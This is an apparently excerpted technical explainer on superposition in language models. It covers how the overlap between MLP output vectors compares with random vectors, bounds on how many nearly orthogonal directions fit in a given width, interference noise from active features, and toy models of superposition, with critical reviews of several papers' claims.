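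Liu and colleagues measured that variance in small networks trained to store 1,000 sparse features in 10 to 100 dimensions. For the longer feature vectors, which tended to belong to the more frequent features, the mean squared cosine was about 1/d, the same as for random vectors. But the variance was lower than for random vectors, and sometimes close to zero, so training had made the overlaps more even without lowering their average.

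Their evidence for real language models is weaker. They found that in OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia models, the mean squared cosine between the unembedding vectors of different tokens roughly follows 1/d, which they count as agreement with the small networks. But random vectors also follow 1/d, so this result alone doesn't show that training arranged the vectors. They also use the vectors' lengths to argue that these models use superposition.

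### The link to singular values

The derivation of the Welch bound used only the eigenvalues of G. These are the squares of the singular values of U, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches its input along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Calling the singular values s₁, …, s_d gives an exact formula:

mean cos² = (s₁⁴ + … + s_d⁴ − n) / (n(n − 1))

For the small layer, the squared singular values are 2 and 1, and (4 + 1 − 3)/6 is again 1/3.

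The mean square cosine can be computed from the dimension-by-dimension matrix UUᵀ, as long as every output vector has length one. UUᵀ has the same non-zero eigenvalues as G, so the squares of its entries have the same sum, although it doesn't contain the individual cosines. For a Mixtral layer, UUᵀ has about 17 million entries, compared with 13 billion in the neuron-by-neuron matrix G.

Random vectors don't reach the Welch bound because their singular values are uneven. When U is a large random matrix with n = 4d, its squared singular values range from about 1 to about 9, with an average of 4, according to the Marchenko–Pastur law.

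A mean squared cosine above 1/d means that the singular values are more uneven than those of random vectors. This can happen when the vectors share a direction or occupy fewer dimensions. If every vector at width 768 has a component of 0.3 along the same direction, the mean squared cosine rises from 0.0013 to about 0.0092, and that direction carries about 9% of the total squared length. If the vectors are random but occupy only half of the 768 dimensions, the mean squared cosine doubles. The singular values can be used to distinguish these cases, because a shared direction produces one very large value, while unused dimensions produce many zeros.

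Singular values can't reveal duplicates, however. The layer with four copies of each direction has perfectly equal singular values.

Researchers often summarize singular values with an effective rank, roughly the number of directions that carry a substantial share of the matrix. Everett, like Garbers and Oh, divides each singular value by the sum of all of them, computes the entropy of the resulting shares and takes its exponential. Wang and colleagues do the same with squared singular values, so their numbers are not comparable with the others. A simpler version, the stable rank, is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value.

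Most published measurements apply these formulas to the raw weights, so long output vectors count for more than short ones, and the results can be misleading about angles. For example, a matrix of 768 perpendicular vectors, 767 of length 1 and one of length 100, has a stable rank of about 1.08. That is close to the value of 1 for vectors that all lie along one line, even though the cosine between any two of these vectors is zero.

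### A case where training did beat chance

*An Empirical Audit of Input Encoders for Multi-Channel Signal Transformers* (Lehtinen, 2026) compared trained vectors with both the formula and the actual starting weights. The models are small transformers that predict a numerical signal from several input channels. Each channel has a learned vector. The model multiplies this vector by the channel's current value and adds the result to a 64-dimensional state, much as an MLP neuron does with its output vector.

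With four channels, the formula predicts a mean absolute cosine of 0.10. Across 20 runs, the average fell from 0.109 before training to 0.042 afterwards, with a decrease in every run. This drop is the evidence that training made the vectors more orthogonal. Lehtinen notes that near-orthogonality after training "would by itself demonstrate nothing", since the vectors were nearly orthogonal to begin with.

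Adding a penalty for overlap during training lowered the average further, to 0.010, but the predictions did not improve.

This result doesn't carry over to MLP layers. Four vectors in 64 dimensions can all be perpendicular, so training could lower their overlaps to zero. In an MLP layer with 4d neurons, training can lower the overlaps very little unless it duplicates directions.

### The comparison for MLP output vectors

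Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for language models in *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?*, while testing whether forcing the rows of weight matrices to be perpendicular helps training. Their smallest model has 360 million parameters, 24 layers, a width of 1,024 and gated MLP layers with 3,072 neurons each. The software stores each output vector as a row of the output projection, so the cosines between rows are the cosines between output vectors.

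They compared each neuron only with the others in the same block of 32, which covers about 1.1 million pairs over all layers, or 1% of the total. In a model without constraints, the order of the neurons is arbitrary, so the blocks should give a fair sample of typical pairs but would miss most of the rare close ones.

Trained output vectors are slightly less orthogonal than random ones. After ordinary training, the mean absolute cosine between them was 0.027, compared with 0.025 for random vectors. In a version that trains each vector's direction and length separately, it was 0.026. In both, 5% of the pairs exceeded 0.066, while the corresponding threshold for random vectors is 0.061 under the normal approximation. These differences are too large to be sampling noise, because the mean over so many random pairs would vary by only about 0.00002.

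The same measurement gave 0.052 and 0.055 for the query and key matrices of the attention layers, about twice the random value, so it does detect structure where there is more of it. The evidence comes from a single trained model for each method, at one size.

Larger blocks have structure that the average cosine does not reveal. In blocks of 1,024 rows from the ordinarily trained model, the mean absolute cosine was 0.028, still close to chance. But the largest eigenvalue of the table of cosines was typically 7.2, compared with 3.9 for random rows, and the stable rank was 146 instead of 260. These figures combine attention and MLP matrices, with nine of every 13 blocks coming from MLP layers. An eigenvalue of 7.2 adds only about 5% to the mean squared cosine expected by chance, so a set of vectors can be noticeably concentrated along one direction while its average overlap hardly changes.

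### Does less overlap make a better model?

In their main experiments, which bear on whether lower overlap would be useful, Hu and colleagues divided the rows of each weight matrix into blocks and forced the rows within each block to be perpendicular. With blocks of 1,024 rows, the 3,072 output vectors of an MLP layer form three complete sets of perpendicular directions, so their mean squared cosine equals the Welch bound, the lowest possible value.

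That model was clearly worse, with a loss (the average error in predicting the next token) of 2.617, compared with 2.462 for the version without constraints between rows. The output vectors may not be the only cause, because the constraint also applied to the attention matrices and greatly reduces the number of possible weight settings. A milder test changed only the MLP matrices, in blocks of 32 rows, and raised the loss by 0.0026. But it made only about 1% of the pairs of output vectors perpendicular, so it is weak evidence about the effect of lower overlap across a whole layer.

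In another variant, the mean absolute cosine between output vectors was 0.038, about one and a half times the random value, but the loss was 2.4619, practically the same as without constraints. This variant also changed all the matrices at once. When the researchers applied a similar change to the output projection alone, the loss rose by about 0.002. These experiments give no sign that an MLP layer benefits from an average overlap below chance, and they suggest that overlap somewhat above chance does little harm.

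### The optimizer and the last layers

The models in that comparison may be closer to random than most because of their optimizer, the algorithm that turns training errors into changes to the weights. Hu and colleagues used Muon, which makes the singular values of each weight-matrix update nearly equal, so the update is about equally strong in every direction it affects. Adam, which was used to train Pythia, LLaMA-2 and many other models, rescales the update to each weight separately.

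Wang and colleagues tracked the singular values of W_out in models with 160 million parameters, using ten random starting points. The singular values stayed much more even throughout training with Muon than with Adam, and they differed less between runs. Output vectors in a model trained with Adam may therefore overlap more than the 0.027 measured with Muon. Comparing the cosines in two models that differ only in the optimizer would test this directly.

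The average for a whole model can also hide differences between layers. Garbers and Oh measured the singular values of eleven trained GPT-2-style models for languages including English, Russian, Chinese and Turkish. The overall size of W_out grew almost linearly with depth, while its effective rank dropped in the last few layers. This suggests that the output vectors near the end of the model are concentrated in fewer directions. But the measurement used raw weights, so a few very long vectors could also explain the drop in effective rank.

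They then initialized new models with singular values similar to those of trained matrices, but this didn't help. Initializing with both the size and the singular values of trained matrices led to a validation perplexity of 22.2, compared with 21.7 for the standard recipe (lower is better). They used only one random seed, so the exact gap is uncertain. But the result fits the idea that singular values leave out much of what changes in a matrix during training, including which directions it uses. The mean squared cosine depends only on singular values, so it leaves out the same information.

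*Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) compares the singular values of Pythia's weight matrices at different training checkpoints with the Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes those of the random starting weights. Training added unusually large values, particularly in query matrices and later layers, while the attention output matrices stayed closer to the law. *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (2022) had earlier found that most singular values in trained networks still follow a slightly modified version of the law. A few strong directions in an otherwise mostly random-looking matrix would explain how it can hold a lot of learned information while the average cosine between its vectors stays near the random baseline.

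### Preserved on purpose?

Other sets of vectors show a similar pattern. *Representational Capacity* reports that in many models, the cosines between trained token embeddings closely resemble those at initialization, except for a small shift towards positive values and a longer positive tail. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* compares random vectors with the directions learned by sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. The learned directions were slightly more likely than random ones to have high cosines.

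*Representational Capacity* suggests that models preserve near-orthogonality because it limits interference between features. That is possible, but preservation alone is weak evidence for it. If training moves two vectors in unrelated directions, they stay nearly perpendicular simply because the space has so many dimensions. Better evidence would be an overlap pattern that chance doesn't produce, such as the unusually even overlaps that Liu and colleagues found in small networks. For MLP output vectors, the known departures from chance are towards slightly more overlap rather than less.

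## How many nearly orthogonal directions fit in a model's width?

The number depends on how much the directions may overlap. In 768 dimensions, the width of the smallest GPT-2, at most 768 directions can be exactly perpendicular. If any two may have an absolute cosine of up to 0.01, the limit rises only to 831. At 0.1, at least 19,683 directions fit, and probably many more. Extra room starts to appear when the tolerance, ε, reaches roughly 1/√d, the root mean square cosine between random vectors in d dimensions. For d = 768, this is about 0.036.

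These counts require every pair to stay within the tolerance, not only the average pair.

### Drawing directions at random

The usual argument for plentiful room draws vectors at random and shows that, with some luck, no two of them overlap much. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give a version that uses only coin tosses:

1. Make m vectors with d entries each, and let a fair coin decide whether each entry is +1/√d or −1/√d. Every vector then has length one.
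2. The cosine between two of them is a sum of d random signs, divided by d. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far such sums stray from their average, puts the chance that the cosine exceeds ε in size at no more than 2 exp(−dε²/2).
3. There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs. Adding up their chances gives less than m² exp(−dε²/2) for the chance that at least one pair exceeds ε.
4. If m is at most exp(dε²/4), this chance is below 1. Some draw must therefore succeed, so a set of m such vectors exists.

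At d = 4,096 and ε = 0.1, the exponent is 10.24, which guarantees about 28,000 directions. Doubling the tolerance to 0.2 quadruples the exponent and guarantees about 6 × 10¹⁷. But at ε = 0.1 and d = 768, the width of the smallest GPT-2, the exponent is only 1.92, and the argument guarantees about 7 directions, fewer than the 768 coordinate axes. At a fixed tolerance, the number of nearly orthogonal directions that fit grows exponentially with d, but at a tolerance of 0.1 this argument guarantees more than d directions only when d is above about 3,200.

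The argument gives a low count because it requires every pair of vectors in the random draw to be nearly orthogonal. We can guarantee more vectors by drawing too many and deleting one from each pair that overlaps too much. If we choose the number drawn, m, to maximize how many remain, we keep about exp(dε²/2)/4 vectors. At ε = 0.1, this raises the guarantee from 28,000 to about 200 million for d = 4,096, but only from 7 to about 12 for d = 768.

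### The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma

Papers on superposition often cite the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma to show that a space has room for many nearly orthogonal directions, although the lemma is about distances. *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma* (Larsen and Nelson, 2016) states that any n points can be mapped into a space whose dimension is proportional to log(n)/ε², with every squared distance changing by a factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Applying the lemma to the origin and the tips of N perpendicular unit vectors gives N nearly orthogonal vectors, because their lengths stay close to 1 and the distances between their tips stay close to √2.

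This detour costs a lot at the widths of real models. Published values for the constant in front of log(n)/ε² run from 8 to 200. Even with 8, *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* gets a guarantee of only 13 directions in 768 dimensions, at the generous tolerance of one third. (The survey rounds one step in its favour, and the exact inequality gives six.)

The lemma is weak here because it has to work for every set of points. Larsen and Nelson proved that for the hardest sets, and for nearly all values of ε, no method can do substantially better. Perpendicular vectors are an easier case. Their tips form a simplex, a set of points that are all the same distance apart, and *The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma is optimal for linear dimensionality reduction* (2014) had already noted that the lemma is not optimal for a simplex when ε is small.

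Jain (2026), in *The Sharp Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma*, proved a sharper version that replaces log(n) with log(2 + ε²n). Put the other way round, n points fit into d dimensions with an error proportional to

√(log(2 + n/d) / d)

The theorem depends on the number of points per dimension, n/d, rather than on n itself. This matters for language models, where n/d may be 4 or 50. The proof repeatedly halves the space, and GPT-5.6 Sol found the construction for each halving after Jain had pointed it to related work. The theorem doesn't specify its constant, so it can't be used to calculate how many nearly orthogonal directions fit in a particular width.

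### Directions from polynomials

Larsen and Nelson mention that Reed–Solomon codes, a type of error-correcting code, yield larger sets of nearly orthogonal vectors than the lemma guarantees when the tolerance is very small. The same idea produces surprisingly large sets at the widths of real models, and one can check them by hand.

The construction needs a finite field, a number system with q elements in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. One exists whenever q is a power of a prime. Split q² coordinates into q blocks of q. For a polynomial p, write 1/√q at position p(x) of block x, for every x, and zeros everywhere else. With q = 3, where arithmetic wraps around after 2, the polynomials x + 1 and 2x + 1 become

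(0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0) / √3 and (0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1) / √3

They agree only in the first block, so their cosine is 1/3. In general, two different polynomials of degree at most t agree at no more than t values of x, so the cosine is at most t/q. There are q^(t+1) such polynomials.

Taking q = 27 and t = 2 gives 19,683 vectors in 729 dimensions, with no cosine between any two above 2/27, or about 0.074. The smallest GPT-2 has a width of 768, so these vectors fit with 39 dimensions left over. Taking q = 64 and t = 6 gives about 4.4 trillion vectors in 4,096 dimensions, with no cosine above 0.094.

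Numerical optimization does better than the polynomials for smaller sets. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* started from random vectors and let each one repel the others and their opposites, somewhat like electric charges. In 768 dimensions, the largest cosine in its best set was 0.057 for 3,000 vectors, which is lower than the polynomials give, and 0.082 for 8,000, which is higher.

### Limits from above

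Alon, in *Perturbed identity matrices have high rank*, proves two upper limits. The first uses the same sum of squared eigenvalues as the Welch bound. Rearranged for a given width, it says that if dε² is below 1, the number of vectors is at most

d(1 − ε²) / (1 − dε²)

The figure of 831 comes from this formula. In 768 dimensions, at a tolerance of 0.0255, the limit is still below 1,536, which is twice the width. At a tolerance of 0.036, the denominator reaches zero and the formula no longer gives a limit.

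For larger tolerances, Alon raises every entry of the Gram matrix to the power k. The diagonal entries stay 1, and the overlaps shrink to at most εᵏ. The new matrix is the Gram matrix of vectors in a larger space, so the first limit applies to it too. This gives an upper limit of the form exp(C dε² log(1/ε)) on the number of vectors, where C is a constant. To find the limit for a given width, one can try different powers and keep the lowest result. For d = 768 and ε = 0.1, this is about 2 × 10³⁸, from the 19th power.

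| Vectors with no cosine above 0.1 | d = 768 | d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed by a perfect random draw | 7 | 28,000 |
| Guaranteed by drawing and deleting | 12 | 200 million |
| Coordinate axes | 768 | 4,096 |
| Polynomial construction | 19,683 | 4.4 × 10¹² |
| Upper limit from powers of the Gram matrix | 2 × 10³⁸ | 10²²⁰ |

The true maximum lies between the last two rows. Other simple methods don't narrow the gap. For example, dividing the area of the sphere by the area of the cap that each vector occupies gives 2.5 × 10¹³⁴ for d = 768 and ε = 0.1 in the survey's calculation. For exactly perpendicular vectors, the same method gives about 7 × 10¹¹⁶, but the correct answer is 768.

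All of this assumes that a feature needs only one direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in a circle, which takes up a plane. They proved that exponentially many such features can also fit, but the exponent in their guarantee shrinks with the square of the number of dimensions per feature. If a space were guaranteed to hold 10¹² single directions, the guarantee for planes would be below 10³. Their upper limit is far higher, so using planes may reduce the number of features that fit by less than this.

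### The output vectors of real models

The MLP output vectors from all 12 layers of the smallest GPT-2 share the same 768 dimensions, so there are 48 vectors per dimension, compared with four for a single layer. The 50,000 or so token embeddings are in the same space too.

The chance baseline from the previous section describes typical pairs, not the closest ones. In a random layer the size of GPT-2's, about one of the 4.7 million pairs should have an absolute cosine above 0.19.

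| Output vectors | Number | Width | Per dimension | Largest cosine expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, one layer | 3,072 | 768 | 4 | 0.186 |
| GPT-2 small, 12 layers | 36,864 | 768 | 48 | 0.216 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, one layer | 11,008 | 4,096 | 2.7 | 0.088 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, 32 layers | 352,256 | 4,096 | 86 | 0.105 |

The values in the last column depend mostly on the number of dimensions and very little on the number of vectors. In LLaMA-2-7B, even 352,256 random vectors would all be within about 6 degrees of perpendicular to one another. The output vectors of a model that wide can therefore all be nearly orthogonal even if training does nothing to separate them.

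Training could still make output vectors closer to orthogonal than chance would, and the difference would appear in the closest pairs. Unlike the root mean square, the largest cosine can fall well below its chance value. In the survey's optimized set of 3,000 vectors it was 0.057, less than a third of the value expected by chance. If a model packed its output vectors carefully, closest neighbours would have unusually low absolute cosines. In a random layer of this size, a neuron's closest neighbour has an absolute cosine of about 0.13, which closest-neighbour searches like the one by Gurnee and colleagues could use as a baseline.

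### A capacity for each model

*Representational Capacity* tries to calculate how many nearly orthogonal directions are available in particular language models. This requires a tolerance for each model, which is the largest cosine two directions can have and still count as nearly orthogonal. The author estimates it as the mean plus two standard deviations of the cosines between token embeddings. This assumes that pairs above the threshold, such as "cat" and "Cat", are mostly similar for a reason, while pairs below it show the incidental overlap present in the model. For Llama 2 7B, the threshold is 0.0645.

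The thresholds separate the paper's two classes of models, with every model either above 0.2 or below 0.1. Some families have models in both classes. Qwen 2.5, for example, has a threshold of 0.21 at 3 billion parameters and 0.075 at 7 billion. The survey's mean of 0.27 and standard deviation of 0.054 for the smallest GPT-2 would give it a threshold of about 0.38, in the upper class. The author doesn't calculate capacities for the upper class because the results would be absurd, such as 2 × 10²⁰ directions for a width of 2,048 and a threshold of 0.25.

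To find out how many vectors fit at a given tolerance, the author optimized sets of 2,000 to 32,000 vectors in up to 4,096 dimensions, using a penalty that falls almost entirely on the largest cosines. A formula of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss type, with ln(k) for k vectors, missed the results by 975% on average. Replacing k with k/d cut the error to 8%:

ε = √(C ln(k/d) / d), or k = d exp(dε²/C), with C ≈ 1.29

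This formula is probably close to correct within the tested range. It has the same form as Jain's theorem, and it correctly gives zero overlap when there are as many vectors as dimensions. For 19,683 vectors in 729 dimensions, it predicts a largest cosine of 0.076, and the polynomial construction achieves 0.074. For all 36,864 output vectors of the smallest GPT-2, it predicts that a largest cosine of 0.08 is possible, compared with 0.216 by chance.

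The capacities are much less certain. For Llama 2 7B, the paper reports about 40 million directions, using a version of the formula with four fitted constants, while the simpler version above gives about 2.2 billion. Both versions fit the optimized sets well, but even 40 million is an extrapolation to over a thousand times the size of the largest set tested. The paper also describes capacity as an upper bound, which is wrong for this model because polynomials of degree at most 4 over a field of 64 elements give 1.07 billion vectors in 4,096 dimensions, with no cosine above 0.0625.

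### Do trained embeddings pack better than random vectors?

*Representational Capacity* argues that training finds a far tighter packing than chance could. The author generated random sets of vectors, kept the best of 1,000 draws for each set size, and found that the largest cosine among k vectors in d dimensions follows ε = √(3.03 ln(k) / d). The coin-toss argument gives 4 instead of 3.03. At a tolerance of 0.0645 and a width of 4,096, the fitted formula allows only 277 vectors, yet Llama 2 7B has 32,000 token embeddings.

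But the formula's tolerance is a limit on the largest cosine in a set, and many pairs exceed 0.0645. If the cosines are roughly normally distributed, about 12 million of the 512 million pairs do. Random vectors also exceed the number the formula allows when the tolerance is set this way. For 32,000 random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the mean plus two standard deviations is 0.031, and at that tolerance the formula allows fewer than four vectors. The same is true for random sets of any size and width, because dε² always comes to 4.

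The embeddings of Llama 2 7B overlap more than random vectors do, and their threshold is twice as high. However the threshold divides between the mean and spread of the cosines, the root mean square cosine must be at least 0.029, compared with 0.016 for random vectors. The embeddings of the other models in the lower class also overlap more than random vectors, with thresholds from 1.4 times the random value for Phi 2 to 4.5 times for Llama 2 70B.

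Similar tokens such as "cat" and "Cat" should be close together, so it seems fair not to count those pairs against the packing. But if we ignore all the pairs above the threshold, a fair comparison would also ignore the closest 2% of random pairs, and the random vectors would still overlap less.

The same confusion affects the capacity estimate. With random embeddings, Llama 2 7B would have a threshold of 0.031 and a capacity of about 86,000. Training makes the embeddings overlap more, which raises the calculated capacity to 40 million even though the model's width is unchanged. The calculation assumes that the model can tolerate as much overlap as its embeddings have, but the measurement doesn't show that it can.

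The paper acknowledges some of these weaknesses. It calls the threshold a heuristic and warns that absolute capacities are unreliable because small changes in the threshold have enormous effects. At a width of 8,192, raising the threshold from 0.05 to 0.09 increases the capacity from 2.4 × 10⁸ to 2 × 10¹⁴. The paper also says that a model need not use all the available directions, and that extending a tolerance from embeddings to features is a hypothesis.

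The author trusts comparisons between models more, and reports that wider models in the lower class tend to have lower thresholds. One suggested explanation is that large models trade capacity for less interference. But chance alone would produce a similar trend, since the threshold for random vectors falls from 0.044 at a width of 2,048 to 0.022 at 8,192.

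## When do small overlaps let a model use more features than dimensions?

Small overlaps let a model use more features than dimensions if few features are active at once and the model can ignore weak signals. A cosine of 0.02 between two features causes little interference by itself, but a feature's overlaps with all the other features active on the same token can add up to a problem.

### The noise from many small overlaps

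Suppose a model stores m features along unit vectors v₁, …, vₘ in a residual stream of width d, and k of them are active with strength 1. The residual stream then holds the sum of those k vectors. To read feature i, a later layer takes the dot product of this sum with vᵢ, which gives

sᵢ + Σ vᵢ · vⱼ

Here sᵢ is 1 if feature i is active and 0 otherwise, and the interference is the sum over all other active features j.

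If the directions are random, each dot product in the sum has mean 0 and variance 1/d. The variances add, so the interference from k active features has a standard deviation of about √(k/d). At a width of 4,096, this is 0.16 for 100 active features and 0.49 for 1,000. At the smallest GPT-2's width of 768, it is 0.36 for 100 active features.

These figures depend on positive and negative overlaps partly cancelling. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by 0.016, so 100 overlaps of the same sign would add up to about 1.6, which is more than the signal. With random signs, the total is typically about 0.16.

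### Why sparsity and a threshold help

The noise, √(k/d), doesn't depend on the number of stored features, m, because inactive features add no noise. A model can therefore store a very large number of features as long as few are active at once. Storing more features does create more chances for error, because each inactive feature has its own reading and a few of these readings will be large by chance.

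If every feature is either 0 or 1, a later layer can remove small interference with a threshold, treating readings above 0.5 as active and the rest as inactive. The table shows how often this goes wrong at a width of 4,096, assuming the interference follows a normal distribution.

| Active features | Noise | False alarms among 100,000 inactive features | Active features missed |
|---|---|---|---|
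| 20 | 0.07 | practically none | practically none |
| 50 | 0.11 | 0.3 | practically none |
| 100 | 0.16 | 69 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.49 | 15,600 | 156 |

With 50 active features, most inputs produce no errors, but with 100, there are almost as many false alarms as real features. A ReLU neuron with a negative bias applies a similar cutoff, outputting zero for every reading below it. The bias also reduces true signals, but larger weights can make up for this.

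Without a threshold, small errors add up across features. With 100 active features and 100,000 inactive ones, the inactive readings have a total squared error of about 2,400. Answering zero for every feature would give a squared error of only 100.

Better linear readouts exist, but there is a limit to how far they can reduce the error. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives this limit for features that are uncorrelated and have equal variance. No linear readout of m features from d dimensions can have a lower total squared error than storing d features perfectly and dropping the rest.

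The survey's smallest example stores two features, f₁ and f₂, in one dimension as h = f₁ − f₂. ReLU(h) recovers f₁ and ReLU(−h) recovers f₂, except when both are active and cancel out. If each feature is active 1% of the time, independently of the other, both are active on one input in 10,000. The average squared error is 0.0002, compared with 0.01 for storing one feature and always outputting zero for the other. The best linear readout explains only half the variance of each feature, no matter how rare the features are.

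The two directions in this example have a cosine of −1, the largest possible overlap. Superposition can therefore work without near-orthogonality if the overlapping features are rarely active together. Small overlaps matter when many features are active at once and any of them might occur together.

### What the output projection loses

When an MLP layer has more neurons than dimensions, W_out doesn't preserve all distances even approximately, so different activation patterns can produce similar outputs. This is true even if the cosines between output vectors are small. W_out turns n activations into d numbers, so at least n − d dimensions of neuron space have no effect on the output. With n = 4d, that is three quarters of them, or 2,304 out of 3,072 in a GPT-2 layer.

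In the small layer from the first section, with output vectors (2, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the lost direction is (1, 2, −2). Adding any multiple of it to the activations leaves the output unchanged. The activations (3, 1, 2) and (4, 3, 0) differ by this vector, which is why both produced (8, 3).

The layer also scales the remaining dimensions by different amounts. If the output vectors are random and have length 1, the non-zero eigenvalues of their Gram matrix range from about 1 to 9. The layer multiplies lengths along each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue, so an activation pattern of length 1 can produce an output of any length from 0 to about 3.

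Individually small cosines can add up because there are so many of them. Each row of the GPT-2 layer's Gram matrix has a 1 on the diagonal and 3,071 other entries. For random vectors, those other entries have a root mean square of about 0.036, so their squares add up to about 4, compared with 1 for the diagonal entry.

W_out preserves sparse patterns much better because they involve only a few of its columns. For a typical set of k neurons in a random layer, with k below d, the output's length is between 1 − √(k/d) and 1 + √(k/d) times the length of the activation pattern. This is the same √(k/d) as in the interference calculation. When comparing two patterns, k must count every neuron active in either.

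At a width of 768, the distance between two patterns with ten different active neurons each stays within 16% of its original value. If each pattern has 307 active neurons, a tenth of the layer, the distance can shrink to 11% of its original value or almost double. A tenth was the low end of the share of active neurons that Geva and colleagues observed in a ReLU model in 2020. Once a comparison involves more than 768 neurons, some differences between patterns disappear completely.

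These are the extremes. A dense pattern chosen without regard to the output vectors usually keeps about the same length, because the eigenvalues, including the zeros, average 1, but this isn't guaranteed for every dense pattern. The layer also doesn't necessarily lose three quarters of its information, because it computes all n activations from the d numbers in the residual stream, so the activations can't vary independently.

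### Toy models of superposition

All of this shows that superposition is possible, but not that training produces it. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues tested this with small networks that compress m feature values into d numbers and try to restore them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W is the direction of feature i, and the network uses the same column to read the feature back. The researchers generated artificial inputs in which each feature was zero with a fixed probability, called its sparsity, and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. They trained the network to minimize the squared error, with more weight on features they had labelled more important.

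With 20 features and five dimensions, a version without the ReLU always kept the five most important features. The ReLU version did the same when the features were dense. As the features became sparser, the ReLU version began to store extra ones in overlapping directions. The less important features shared directions first, and eventually the most important ones did too. Networks with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved similarly.

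To explain this, Elhage and colleagues split the loss by the number of active features. When features are very sparse, almost every nonzero input has a single active feature. On these inputs, negative overlaps add no loss because the ReLU sets the negative readings to zero. A slightly negative b lets the ReLU zero out the readings from small positive overlaps too. The remaining loss from overlaps comes from inputs with several active features, which become rare as sparsity increases.

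The network switched to superposition suddenly. With two features and one dimension, it either ignored one feature or stored the two in opposite directions. Small changes in sparsity or importance could switch it from one solution to the other.

How sparse features must be to share dimensions depends on the set-up, and they don't always need to be extremely sparse. Shi and colleagues describe a related toy model by Scherlis and colleagues in which features share dimensions only if the average of their fourth power is more than three times the square of their variance. A feature that equals 1 or −1 with equal probability when active, and 0 otherwise, meets this condition if it is active less than a third of the time.

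### The shapes that features form

When all features were equally important and equally sparse, the directions formed regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions and measured what fraction of a dimension each feature had to itself:

Dᵢ = |wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ · wⱼ)²

Here wᵢ is the vector of feature i, ŵᵢ is the same vector scaled to length one, and the sum includes i itself. A feature whose nonzero vector is perpendicular to all others has a value of 1. The measured values clustered at particular fractions, each corresponding to a shape.

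| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Dimensions per feature | Cosines within the shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | −0.33 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | −0.5 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | −1 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | 0.31 and −0.81 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 | several values |

Different shapes occupied perpendicular parts of the space, so features interfered only with others in the same shape. This limits how many features can interfere at once, but the model can still confuse some inputs. In a triangle, the three vectors add up to zero, so an input with all three features equally active has the same representation as an input with no active features.

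Most of these cosines are zero and the others are large, whereas output vectors in language models mostly have small, non-zero cosines like those of random vectors. The researchers thought the shapes seemed "too elegant to be true" and were probably in part a peculiarity of the toy model. Features in real models also differ in frequency and importance, which distorts the shapes. For example, making one feature in a pentagon more frequent pushed the other four away from it.

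Extreme sparsity produces a pattern closer to near-orthogonality. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained similar networks on features that were active only 0.1% of the time. They found no clean shapes, but the overlaps stayed below a clear upper limit. This limit helps a network with thresholds, because a single negative constant can then cancel the interference from any one active feature.

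### Does interference explain why wider models are better?

Liu and colleagues adapted the toy model to study how the loss depends on width. They controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay, which normally shrinks the weights slightly at every training step. Their negative weight decay instead pulled every feature vector towards length one. With strong weight decay, the network stored about as many features as it had dimensions, and the vectors for the remaining features shrank to almost nothing. With weak or negative weight decay, it stored nearly all 1,000 features in 10 to 100 dimensions.

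With little superposition, the loss came mainly from the features the network dropped, so how fast it fell with width depended on how common those features were. With strong superposition, the loss was roughly proportional to 1/d across a wide range of feature frequencies. In networks with 10,240 features and between 8 and 1,024 dimensions, the researchers fitted exponents of 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89 for three frequency distributions, where 1 means exactly 1/d. The loss fell faster when a few features were far more common than the rest.

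This may be because the interference noise has a variance of k/d, so the squared error it causes should halve when the width doubles and double when twice as many features are active. Consistent with this, Liu and colleagues found that the loss was roughly proportional to the expected number of active features.

But this calculation assumes random directions, so a loss proportional to 1/d isn't evidence that training arranged the features carefully. Better evidence is that the longer feature vectors in most of the toy networks overlapped more evenly than random vectors would. There were also at most about d²/2 of these longer vectors, which is close to the maximum number of directions that can all have equal overlaps.

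For language models, Liu and colleagues treated every token as a feature and its unembedding vector as the feature's direction. They found a rough 1/d trend in the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia models, but it was too noisy for them to fit a line, and random vectors would also produce it. Their other evidence of strong superposition is that all tokens have vectors of substantial length and tokens far outnumber dimensions, but a matrix of random numbers would also meet both conditions.

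They then measured the loss of these models on four sets of text and fitted a single exponent to all the results, with a separate constant for each combination of model family and text. The exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04, and a similar analysis of published results for the Chinchilla models gave 0.88 ± 0.06. Both are close to the value of 1 in the toy model.

This agreement is suggestive but doesn't show that interference causes the trend. Wider models in these families usually have more layers and always have more parameters, so the fit can't isolate the effect of width. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that depth probably contributes and suggest its contribution may follow a similar law. Training models that differ only in width would be a more direct test, as would checking whether overlaps between unembedding vectors are more even than chance would produce.

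### How many active features can a layer read?

The √(k/d) estimate describes typical combinations of features. Garg and colleagues studied the stricter requirement that a single linear readout recover every combination of up to k active features with an error below ε. If no two directions overlap by more than ε/k, the readout meets this requirement even when all the overlaps have the same sign. Random directions have overlaps this small at a width proportional to k² log(m)/ε².

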